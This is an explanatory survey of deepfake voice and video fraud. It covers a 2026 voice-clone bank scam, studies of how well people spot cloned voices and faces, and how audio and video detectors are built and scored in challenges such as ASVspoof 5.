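# Detecting deepfake voices and videos used in fraud

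## Cloned voices and faces in fraud, and how well people spot them

A deepfake is speech, an image or a video that a neural network has made or altered to pass for a real recording. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as someone their victim trusts, such as a relative in trouble or a company's chief executive, or to convince a bank that they are one of its customers. Detecting a deepfake means deciding whether a recording, a call or a face on a screen is genuine. People do this by ear and eye, and some organisations also use detectors, software that scores how likely a recording is to be fake.

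Fraudsters targeted Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026, and the case became public that September. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. He then received a phone call in the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm, who confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to pay, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. About €53 million has been recovered and about €36 million is still missing; the published figures do not explain the remaining €6 million or so. In Corriere della Sera's account, which broke the story and is retold in il Giornale's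 *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, and forged emails from the law firm then supplied the account details.

The sourcing for all this is thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and both banks declined to comment. Neither article mentions a recording of the call or any analysis of one, so outsiders have only the sources' word that software produced the lawyer's voice.

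### How the fakes are made

Text-to-speech software can read new text in an imitation of someone's voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that an encoder network reduces a sample of the person's speech to a compact description of the voice, which a decoder network then applies to the text. Voice conversion applies the same description to another recording instead of to text. The fraudster speaks, and the software keeps the words and much of the delivery but replaces the voice. This is useful on a live call because the fraudster can hesitate, interrupt and answer back.

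Face swapping replaces one person's face in a picture with another's. For video, the software swaps the face in each frame and then joins the frames. Other programs generate a new face or blend two similar faces into one. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist whose experiments are described below, said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that her team's voice clones required little skill, a few minutes of recordings and almost no money.

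### Three settings and two kinds of error

With fraud, the question of whether a voice or video is fake comes up in three quite different settings. One is forensic examination, where an expert has a recording and plenty of time. According to *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025), the expert must establish whether a questioned recording is a clone before comparing it with a suspect's voice, because speaker-identification software becomes much less reliable on clones. Questioned recordings are often short and noisy.

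On a live call, the person who answers has to judge whether the caller is genuine while talking, usually without knowing there is any reason to. Detection software can help only if it works within seconds and someone has allowed it to listen in. In an automated check, the fraudster needs to deceive only a program, such as a bank's speaker verification software, which compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, or an identity service's software, which compares a face on camera with the photograph on a document. The Fideuram case was a live call, and the victim had only his own hearing to help him detect the fake.

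People and software can make two kinds of error when judging a recording. A false positive is a genuine recording judged fake, and a false negative is a fake judged genuine. Detectors usually produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. If high scores mean "probably fake", everything above the threshold counts as fake. Raising the threshold then wrongly flags fewer genuine callers but lets more fakes through, and lowering it does the reverse.

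To summarize a detector's performance in a single number, researchers find the threshold at which its two error rates are equal. That shared rate is the equal error rate, or EER, and lower is better. If a test contains 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fake ones, and the detector misjudges 50 of each at some threshold, the EER is 5%. Researchers find this threshold knowing which clips are fake, but a bank has to set its own before the next call comes in, and may then see quite different error rates. In ASVspoof, a series of public competitions for voice detectors, "miss" means a false positive and "false alarm" means a false negative, the reverse of what most people would expect.

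### Listening to strangers

On most phone calls, the listener is still the only one who can detect a cloned voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked listeners to judge separately who was speaking and whether the speaker was real. They recorded 220 Americans and used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone each person's voice from their answers to just two prompts.

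In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When a real voice was paired with its own clone, listeners took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners could usually tell real people apart. The median listener said "same" for only 11% of the pairs from different people with similar voices, and for all of the pairs from one real speaker.

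For the second question, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and called each one real or AI-generated. Half of the clips were clones. Barrington and colleagues report that listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Both figures are needed to judge accuracy, because a listener who called every voice fake would catch 100% of the clones. The false negative rate was therefore 39.2% and the false positive rate 32.6%. Given 1,000 clones and 1,000 real voices, such listeners would accept 392 clones as real and reject 326 real voices as fake. About 65% of the voices they called fake would be clones.

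The question of who is speaking is closer to what fraud victims face than the question of whether the voice is human. People who answer the phone want to know who is calling, and a cloned voice sounds convincingly like a particular person's. Few of them wonder whether the caller is human.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners came even closer to guessing. They cloned 40 human voices with the same service, using about four minutes of speech each, and asked 50 British listeners to judge whether each recording was human. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, which was not a statistically significant difference. The team then repeated the test with generic synthetic voices, which imitate nobody, added to the mix. This time listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of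 the real voices to be human, but only 39% of the generic ones. Experience with the voice of a navigation app or an automated switchboard may therefore give people a poor idea of what a clone sounds like.

These numbers may be somewhat pessimistic because the researchers removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every recording, including the human ones. They wanted ideal examples of both real and fake speech, and a fraudster might well clean up a fake in the same way. But real callers breathe and stumble, and the cleaning removed these signs that a voice is human.

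The same experiments also found that how far people trust a real voice depends on what else they have been hearing, which bears on every figure in this field. Listeners who heard the 40 human recordings alongside generic voices judged them to be human 81% of the time. Another group heard the same recordings alongside the clones and judged them to be human 62% of the time.

People were somewhat better at catching fakes in older tests. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, recruited 529 listeners in English and Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time recognised 73.0% of the fakes and 67.8% of the genuine clips. Others heard the real and fake versions of the same sentence together and picked out the fake in 85.6% of trials, but people on the phone have no real version for comparison. The researchers acknowledged that they used only one speaker per language and a synthesis method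 that was already dated.

Although speech synthesis has improved since 2021, people's accuracy at spotting fakes has hardly changed, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In the study's online listening game, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on fakes from 138 generators (the models or programs that produce fakes). Their accuracy on fakes was 71.2%, compared with 72.9% in the same game in 2021. Accuracy on genuine speech fell further, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of all recorded speech.

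That may be true, but the data have other possible explanations. Some of the genuine clips in the newer game came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so the players were not judging the same real voices. Lavan and colleagues also found that good clones made listeners doubt real voices within a single test. If the same thing happened here, the better fakes in the newer game would lower the score on genuine speech even if attitudes to ordinary phone calls had not changed.

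The steady 71% is an average that includes many older generators, whose fakes players caught easily. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, which a fraudster can subscribe to, and Barrington and colleagues found almost the same rate with ElevenLabs clones. Roughly 60% is therefore a fair estimate of how often an alert listener who doesn't know the speaker catches a current commercial clone, though such a listener also rejects about a third of genuine voices.

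### Faces and video

A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues (2024), which pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people spot deepfakes across all media with an average accuracy of 55.5%, as Müller and Choong report. Guessing would give 50%. The average for audio was higher, at 62%, but *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of research on voice identity, notes that this figure rests on only eight effect sizes and has a wide confidence interval.

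Pehlivanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, compared people with machine-learning detectors on deepfake images and videos. People performed at chance on the deepfake images and tended to judge them real, while the detectors did well. On deepfake videos, people beat the detectors. That result comes from particular detectors and particular videos, and the quality of the fakes matters greatly. In an older experiment by Korshunov and Marcel, which *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (2024) summarises, viewers caught 71% of low-quality deepfake videos but only 24% of high-quality ones. Viewers in this line of research judge genuine videos to be genuine 60 to 75% of the time, so they accepted the high-quality fakes about as often as genuine videos.

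According to the same review, people seem to recognise deepfakes by taking in the face as a whole, and they do worse when it is upside down or partly covered. That casts doubt on advising staff to look for glitches around the mouth or hairline. A small, compressed video-call window also makes it hard to judge a whole face, yet money is at risk on these calls. In the best-known case, from early 2024, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a call with a deepfake of his company's chief financial officer. The experiments above used finished clips, so they didn't test how well people spot a fake face that reacts to them.

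### From the listening test to the scam call

At least in the tasks about real and fake, every listener in these tests knew that some clips were fake, and usually about half were. The listeners heard clean audio and had nothing at stake. Fraud victims don't know to expect a fake, rarely encounter one, hear poorer audio and have something to lose. Barrington et al. and Mai et al. both expect people to do worse when their attention is elsewhere.

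Researchers have seldom tested people without warning, for ethical reasons. In 2019 Tu, Doupé and colleagues did so with ordinary scam calls in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, running ten phone-phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who did not know they were being tested. According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), victims who had entered Social Security digits and answered a follow-up survey named the company's caller ID, which the researchers had faked, as something that convinced them. So what persuades a victim may have little to do with the voice. In the Fideuram case, too, a written message had prepared the chairman for the call.

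*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise synthetic voices in scam calls. Two men and two synthetic voices read the opening lines of calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, and 22 listeners judged which voices were human. Their accuracy was 37.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The study had too few listeners and voices to establish a general detection rate, and its synthetic voices were generic rather than clones of people the listeners knew. The listeners' explanations are more useful. They relied on pauses, filler words and signs of emotion as marks of a human speaker, but the script included "uh" and "um" for both the human and synthetic voices, and a fraudster can add them too.

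*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to an actual family scam. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person let their voice be cloned, and the other received a call in that voice from what looked like the usual number. The cloned voice and familiar number together were highly persuasive, especially when the call was about a family emergency. Fourteen participants are too few to estimate a success rate. Participants wanted families to agree on a codeword, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

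Victims often know the real voice well, unlike the listeners in most experiments. Lavan and colleagues suggest that a clone good enough to fool strangers might not fool a partner or close friend. The evidence so far is mixed. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80% for familiar ones. The paper's own test found almost no such benefit. It used real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities, and the 28 Spanish listeners got 76.7% right when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, knowing a celebrity's voice is different from knowing a relative's, and a test with 28 listeners might miss a moderate effect.

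In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) had 47 people rate recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and had 47 strangers rate the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy and competent than the real recordings, while friends rated them the same or lower. People who know a voice therefore do seem to notice that something is off in a clone. But the participants were giving ratings, and a listener can find a friend's voice slightly less trustworthy than usual and still believe it is the friend. Familiarity may even help the fraudster. Molesini, if the accounts are right, was deceived because he recognised the lawyer. CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* reports that listeners judged familiar celebrity voices partly on a subjective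 impression of the speaker, and suggests that past experience with a person can keep people from listening carefully.

Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions, because they found that listeners did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, the median score was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The advice is sensible, but their clones were all text-to-speech, with software reading out transcripts of people's spontaneous speech. The advantage of unscripted speech may shrink or vanish with voice conversion, which carries over the fraudster's own hesitations and rhythm.

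Training people to spot fakes has had disappointing results. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their listeners before the test, which improved their accuracy by less than four percentage points. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 Mandarin speakers about twelve minutes of voices labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards, the listeners' brain activity differed between the two kinds of speech, but their ability to tell them apart had not improved significantly. Their readiness to say "AI" did change, perhaps because two thirds of the training voices were synthetic. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after fifteen, but part of that gain may come from weaker players giving up sooner.

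People can catch more deepfakes just by calling more things fake, without getting better at telling fake from real. Mai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with face images in which examples and hints helped people catch more deepfakes but also made them reject more genuine photographs. A bank that trained its call-centre staff this way might stop a few more impostors, but it would also turn away more real customers.

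## Building and scoring a voice detector: the ASVspoof challenges

A detector can measure details of a recording that are too brief or too faint for a listener to notice. Researchers train it on thousands of recordings labelled genuine or fake, until it can give a new recording a useful score. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that won part of ASVspoof 5, the latest of the ASVspoof competitions. The description is detailed enough to follow one recording through the detector.

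### From waveform to score

The detector receives a caller's speech as a waveform, a list of measurements of the sound wave. At 16,000 measurements a second, four seconds of speech give 64,000 numbers. The detector passes these to wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech model. This large network learned the patterns of speech by filling in masked stretches of unlabelled audio. For every 20 milliseconds of audio, it produces 1,024 numbers, called features, which describe the sound at that moment and how it fits with the sounds around it. Four seconds of speech give about 200 sets of features.

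A much smaller network, the classifier, reduces these features to a single score. Chen and colleagues trained the speech model and the classifier together, so that the features adapted to distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. In ASVspoof, a high score means the recording is probably genuine. The software accepts recordings that score above the threshold and rejects the rest.

The classifier can be very simple. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) left WavLM, another self-supervised speech model, unchanged. They added one layer that picks out patterns in neighbouring features, an average over the whole recording, and a final layer that gives one score for "genuine" and one for "fake".

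### What gives a fake away

Most voice generators finish with a vocoder, a program that turns a coarse description of the sound into a waveform. Many traces of synthesis come from this step. According to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026), the burst of air in a "p", "t" or "k" lasts only 5 to 20 milliseconds, while a vocoder typically works from sound averaged over 10 to 25 milliseconds. This smears the burst. The hiss of an "s" is random noise, to which vocoders tend to add a faint metallic tone. Generators also have trouble with "m" and "n", where sound resonates in the nose and mouth at once. Vowels are more regular, and vocoders reproduce them well.

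Other traces appear over longer stretches of speech. The balance of frequencies may be too smooth, the pitch may move oddly, and breaths and pauses may come in the wrong places. Complete silence can also indicate a fake, because a real room always has some background noise.

The traces that matter vary from one fake to another. Taylor and colleagues measured which moments of a recording contributed most to their detector's output. Pauses and other non-speech held about 25% of the evidence for "genuine" for one kind of fake, but only 7% for another that the detector caught about equally well. The important speech sounds also differed from speaker to speaker. The method shows which parts of a recording the detector was sensitive to, but not exactly why it gave a particular score. Still, the results suggest that a fixed checklist is unlikely to explain every score to a customer or a court.

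A detector can also learn from flaws in the dataset. Chhibber and colleagues note that in the ASVspoof 2019 data, the silences in fake recordings contained exact zeros, while those in genuine recordings contained faint room noise. A detector could do well on that test just by finding the zeros, which a fraudster's phone call wouldn't contain.

### Noise, compression and averaging

Noise and compression can hide the traces of synthesis or leave traces of their own, so a detector trained only on clean audio may fail on a phone call. Teams therefore deliberately degrade their training data. Chen and colleagues added background noise and room echo, and compressed the recordings with several codecs. For some models they also removed the higher frequencies, as a telephone line does. They made these changes to both genuine and fake recordings, which should keep a detector from treating poor audio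 quality as a sign of a fake. They also made new fakes with extra vocoders and a speech generator, so that the detector would train on a wider range.

The team's final score was a weighted average of the scores from twelve models, built from three designs and four sets of training data. Averaging cancels out some errors because different models make different mistakes, but it requires running twelve large networks on every recording, which was not factored into the competition's rankings. The team set the weights by hand according to how each model did on a subset of the test recordings, for which the organisers gave feedback during the competition, so the final result may slightly overstate the system's performance.

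### The series and its fifth edition

ASVspoof grew out of a 2013 conference session on attacks against automatic speaker verification, the "ASV" in its name. The first challenge, in 2015, used the speech synthesis and voice conversion of the time, and a 2017 edition covered replayed recordings of real voices. In 2019 the organisers introduced fakes from neural networks, and in 2021 they added the effects of compression and transmission. These editions drew mainly on studio recordings of about 100 speakers. ASVspoof 5 followed in 2024. In three papers titled *ASVspoof 5*, its organisers Wang, Delgado and colleagues published the rankings (2024), documented the recordings (2025) and analysed the results (2026). Other groups now run similar contests. For *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on more than 100,000 compressed, noisy or otherwise altered recordings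 in six languages and language varieties.

For ASVspoof 5, the organisers took genuine speech from almost 2,000 volunteers who had recorded audiobooks at home on their own microphones. No speaker appears in both the training and the test data. The fakes in the training data were made with eight methods, which ASVspoof calls attacks, and those in the test data with 16 others. The test for detectors contains 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. To remove shortcuts like the zeros of 2019, the organisers evened out peak loudness in the test recordings, trimmed the silence at each end and cut the recordings to random lengths. They didn't change the training recordings, so a detector that had learned such a shortcut would gain little from it in the test.

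Fifty-three teams took part. They could enter a track for detectors alone or one for speaker verification systems that also had to withstand fakes. Each track had a closed condition, in which teams could train their detectors only on the challenge's own data, and an open condition, in which they could add other data and self-supervised speech models as long as none of it overlapped with the test data.

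### How well the detectors did

The organisers supplied two baseline detectors that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data. On the new test, their equal error rates (EERs) were 36.04% and 29.12% (Wang et al., 2024). The best closed entry, from a team known only as T32, reached 8.61%. The best open entry, the twelve-model detector of Chen and colleagues (team T45), reached 2.59%.

T45's closed entry had an EER of 14.33%, so its error rate was more than four fifths lower under the open rules. Extra training data accounts for some of the improvement, since the team added recordings from ASVspoof 2021 and from its own business. But the speech models probably mattered more. Team T47 entered the open condition without one and scored 9.18%, the same as in the closed condition. That score ranked second in the closed condition but 26th out of 34 in the open one. Taylor and colleagues' simple detector,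 which was not a challenge entry, also suggests that speech models mattered more. Using WavLM's features and no labelled data beyond the challenge's training set, it reached 8.52%, about the same as T32's combination of three models.

The hardest fakes to detect in the closed condition came from MaryTTS, an old program that cuts recordings of a person into short pieces and joins them into new sentences. Chen and colleagues' closed entry had an EER of 31.80% on MaryTTS, but much lower EERs on most newer generators.

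MaryTTS was probably hard to detect because it has no vocoder. All eight training attacks used the same type of neural vocoder, so a detector that had learned its traces would find none in the pieces of real speech that MaryTTS uses. In the open condition, however, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect, and T45's EER on it fell to 2.06%. The speech models may not fully explain this improvement either. Open entrants could train on earlier ASVspoof data, which includes MaryTTS fakes, so some detectors had probably already seen examples from this generator. The hardest attack in the open condition was YourTTS, a freely available voice cloner, on which T45 had an EER of 9.62%.

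Seven of the 16 test attacks included audio that the organisers had altered to mislead detectors or speaker verification. These alterations generally raised error rates, but the open entries were much less affected, doing somewhat worse on altered fakes than on ordinary ones.

### Putting a price on errors

The EER treats both kinds of error as equally important. The organisers therefore ranked detectors by a cost instead:

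cost = 1.90 × false positive rate + false negative rate

The weight of 1.90 assumes that 5% of recordings are fake, that rejecting a genuine recording has a cost of 1, and that accepting a fake has a cost of 10. The average cost per recording is then 0.95 × 1 × the false positive rate, plus 0.05 × 10 × the false negative rate. Dividing by 0.05 × 10, or 0.50, gives the formula, since 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.90. A single false negative has ten times the cost of a single false positive, but the false positive rate gets more weight because genuine recordings are 19 times as common as fakes. Accepting every recording gives a cost of 1.0 under the formula, so a detector that scores 1.0 is no better than having no detector.

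The official ranking used the lowest cost that each detector could achieve at any threshold, which, like the EER, requires the right answers. The organisers also calculated the cost at a threshold they had fixed in advance. The two can be very different, as these results from the 2024 paper show:

| Entry | Condition | EER | Lowest possible cost | Cost at preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better baseline | Closed | 29.12% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
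| T32 | Closed | 8.61% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| T24 | Closed | 10.43% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| T45 | Open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| T27 | Open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.14 |

T45 separated genuine from fake better than any other system, but it was useless at the preset threshold. The problem was calibration, meaning how well scores can be read as strength of evidence. The preset threshold was designed for scores that are log-likelihood ratios. Such a score is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the recording is genuine than if it is fake, so a score of 0 favours neither side. Under the assumed costs and the 5% share of fakes, accepting a recording has the lower expected cost whenever this ratio exceeds 1/1.90, or about 0.53. The threshold is therefore −log 1.90, about −0.64.

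T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold of −0.64, so the software accepted every recording. This gave T45 no false positives, a false negative rate of 100% and a cost of 1.0.

Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed this by treating each score y as a probability and replacing it with log(y/(1 − y)). A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.1 becomes −2.2, which is now well below the threshold. The order of the recordings stays the same, and so does the EER, but the preset threshold now corresponds to an original score of about 0.34 and separates the two classes. The detection cost fell sharply, nearly to the lowest that any rescaling could achieve. This formula suits only scores that behave like probabilities. T27 used a more general method, logistic regression, which learns from labelled recordings how to rescale the scores.

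T45 broke no rule, since the organisers encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them. Its result was not unusual, as 14 of the 34 open entries had a cost of 1.0 at the preset threshold. A buyer who sees only an EER cannot tell such a detector from one that is ready to use.

### Phone lines and neural codecs

The organisers passed many of the test recordings, both genuine and fake, through codecs. Some conditions kept only the lower frequencies, as traditional phone lines do, and one simulated calls from a phone to a call centre. Detectors did worse on this narrow-band audio than on wider-band audio from conventional codecs. This matters because much fraud happens by phone.

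Encodec, which compresses and rebuilds sound with a neural network, made detection hardest, both alone and after MP3 compression. In the closed condition, the best entry had a lowest possible cost of 0.35 on Encodec recordings, and the next best had 0.55. In the open condition, the top three entries stayed below 0.2. The median for the better half of open entries was 0.26 on Encodec recordings, compared with less than 0.2 for other kinds of compression.

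A neural codec rebuilds speech in much the same way as a vocoder, and can leave similar traces on a genuine voice. ASVspoof 5 counts such a recording as genuine, because it defines a fake as the product of speech synthesis or voice conversion. Some participants questioned this definition. Wang and colleagues add that neural noise reduction might leave similar traces. A detector that relies on vocoder traces could therefore reject an honest customer because of the app they called from.

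### Protecting speaker verification

A bank that identifies customers by voice needs to reject both fakes and real people who are not the customer. The organisers' speaker verification software had an EER of 5% when the impostors were other people, and much higher EERs against fakes. The software checks only whether a voice resembles the customer's, so a good clone can pass.

The second track therefore used an error score that covers three errors: rejecting the customer, accepting another person and accepting a fake. Speaker verification without a detector scored 0.69. Adding one of the baseline detectors reduced this only to 0.68, so this weak detector gave almost no protection. T45 won both conditions, scoring 0.28 in the closed one and 0.076 in the open one. These scores can't be compared directly with those for detectors alone, because the formula gives errors different weights and this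 track left out Encodec, MP3 and M4A recordings.

All the leading teams combined separate systems for speaker verification and fake-voice detection. Chen and colleagues' system verifies the speaker first and gives a fixed low score to any caller whose voice does not match the stored sample. If the caller passes, the detector's score decides the result. The team used one model for verification and twelve for detection, and other leading teams also used more models for detection than for verification.

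*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower EER of 0.16% for detecting fakes similar to those in the detector's training data, but the detector had trouble with unfamiliar collections, including ASVspoof 5.

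## Testing a detector on voices and videos it was not trained on

The fakes in the ASVspoof 5 test came from other generators than those in the training data, but all the genuine speech came from the same collection of home-recorded audiobooks. To see how detectors cope without that common background, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited the teams behind the five best open entries to run them on other collections. Four agreed, though not the winner, T45. They scored samples of 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings, with these equal error rates (EERs):

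| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |

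In-the-Wild contains real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites. These clips are closer to what a fraudster might use than the studio recordings in the older ASVspoof editions, but all four detectors did worse on ASVspoof 2019 than on In-the-Wild.

Error rates on fakes from 2019 were four to six times as high as on ASVspoof 5, so improvements in generators cannot be the only reason detectors fail. The genuine speech was also different, since the speakers in 2019 read sentences in a studio. A detector can therefore fail on any recording unlike its training data, whether newer or older. The EERs may understate the problem, because each is calculated with a threshold chosen to suit the collection being tested.

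Wang and colleagues also trained a simpler detector on different combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training data, and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. When trained on ASVspoof 5 alone, it had an EER of 15.20% on the pooled test recordings. Adding the 2015 data lowered this to 12.65%, the best result of any combination, but raised the EER on Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, from 21.68% to 25.88%. No combination gave an acceptable error rate on every set.

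This simpler detector, trained only on ASVspoof 5, had an EER of 2.50% on In-the-Wild, well below those of the four leading entries. The two tests may not have used the same clips, but the gap is large enough to suggest that competition rankings are a poor guide to how a detector will do on other data.

### Unseen generators and unfamiliar microphones

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect fakes from unseen generators, meaning those whose output was absent from the detector's training data. In its speech track, the training fakes came from 20 generators. The test fakes came from 25 others, and the organisers played some of them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. The recordings covered 96 languages, and some of the genuine test speech came from smart glasses, phones and microphones in cars. Teams could use general-purpose speech models but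 no outside collections of deepfakes.

The organisers ranked detectors by macro-F1, which starts from two quantities for each class. For the genuine class, precision is the share of clips labelled genuine that really are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine clips that the detector labels genuine. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for genuine and fake speech. About 86% of the test clips were fake, so a program that labeled every clip fake would be right about 86% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be only about 46%, because its F1 for genuine speech would be zero. Unlike the EER, macro-F1 depends on the threshold a team chose before the test.

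The organisers' best detector scored 99.70% on development recordings, whose fakes came from the same 20 generators as the training data, but 76.73% on the test. The winning team reached 90.71% by combining three detectors trained on speech altered by codecs, noise and simulated loudspeaker playback.

Most of the missed fakes came from a few sources. The five leading entries caught nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 72.8% of those from the vocoder BigVGAN. They caught 83.2% and 86.7% of the fakes in the two sets of replayed speech. Replaying a fake adds the sound of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone that re-records it, which can mask traces of synthesis. A fraudster can replay a fake into a call by holding a phone up to a speaker.

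The entries also rejected genuine speech. On the 3D-Speaker collection, the fifth-placed entry accepted only 16.7% of the genuine clips, and the most accurate of the five there accepted 80.0%. Language made less difference. The five entries averaged 81.7% on languages with fewer than 100 clips in the training and development data and 86.8% on those with at least 1,000, and the winner's score hardly varied.

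In the RADAR challenge, Luong and colleagues tested detectors on fakes from ten of the newest text-to-speech systems, including the commercial services of ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Cartesia and freely available programs such as Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3.0. The best EER was 5.10%, which is encouraging for speech that was also degraded by compression, noise and echo. But teams could train on any public data, so their detectors may have learned from some of the same generators. The fakes from the commercial services also used stock voices rather than clones of particular people.

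For comparison, the organisers ran a public detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with the AASIST classifier. Its developers had trained it on ASVspoof 2019. Its EER on RADAR was 42.6%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same design had reached an EER of 0.82% on the phone and internet calls of ASVspoof 2021.

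Singh and colleagues, who work for the detector company UncovAI, made 12,000 fake clips with three recent generators and found that detectors that did well on one generator could fail on another. A detector built on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, had particular trouble with a generator based on a large language model. They also report almost perfect results for UncovAI's own detector, which call for caution because the company sells it.

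### How video detectors work

A video detector usually samples some frames, often crops them to the face, and looks for several kinds of trace. In a face swap, the two sides of the border between the generated face and the real head can differ slightly in colour, sharpness or noise. Researchers can train a detector to find such borders without using deepfakes, by blending a photograph with an altered copy of itself. A detector can also check texture, because many generators build a large picture by enlarging a smaller one, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels.

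Other cues appear only over time. A generated face may flicker, or its features may shift from frame to frame in ways that real skin and bone don't. Some detectors also check whether the lip movements match the sound, since lips have to close for "p", "b" and "m". This check works best when software has fitted new words to an existing face. It is less useful against a live face swap, where the mouth follows the fraudster's own speech.

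Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a product from their company, BitMind, that combines several of these methods. Its model for videos of people crops each frame to the face and passes it through several large image networks. Another network analyses movement, and one more checks for unusual frequency patterns in the picture. The software scores short groups of frames and gives more weight to the groups with the most confident scores. Its standard mode samples only about 16 frames from a video, so it could miss a brief alteration. A slower mode covers the whole video.

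Compression removes much of this evidence by discarding fine detail, including the texture patterns, and it can blur the border of a swapped face. Shrinking a picture merges the neighbouring pixels whose relations a detector examines. Dropped frames interrupt movement, and a delay between sound and picture can make a genuine speaker's lips seem out of sync with the voice.

Miyachi and Uys measured part of this effect on still images of faces. They used AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. BitMind's AUC was 0.936 on the original images, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. It rose to 0.996 after a neural network sharpened the faces, perhaps because the sharpening left its own traces.

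### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

Most test collections contain fakes that researchers made themselves. Deepfake-Eval-2024 instead consists of material that people encountered online during 2024, collected from social media, deepfake-detection websites and public submissions. Singh and colleagues report that it contains 44 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

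According to Miyachi and Uys, leading open-source detectors lost 45 to 50% of their AUC on this material compared with academic tests. A detector that had scored close to 1.0 would therefore do little better than guessing. Singh and colleagues report a loss of about 50% for audio. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. On video, the best commercial product had an AUC of 0.79 and the best open-source detector 0.63. On images, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56.

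Those results apply to fakes from 2024 and the detectors of that time. BitMind's April 2026 version scored 0.822 on the same videos, only slightly better than 0.79, though the product is at least a year newer. The company also reports that the detector caught 24% of the fakes when its threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine videos.

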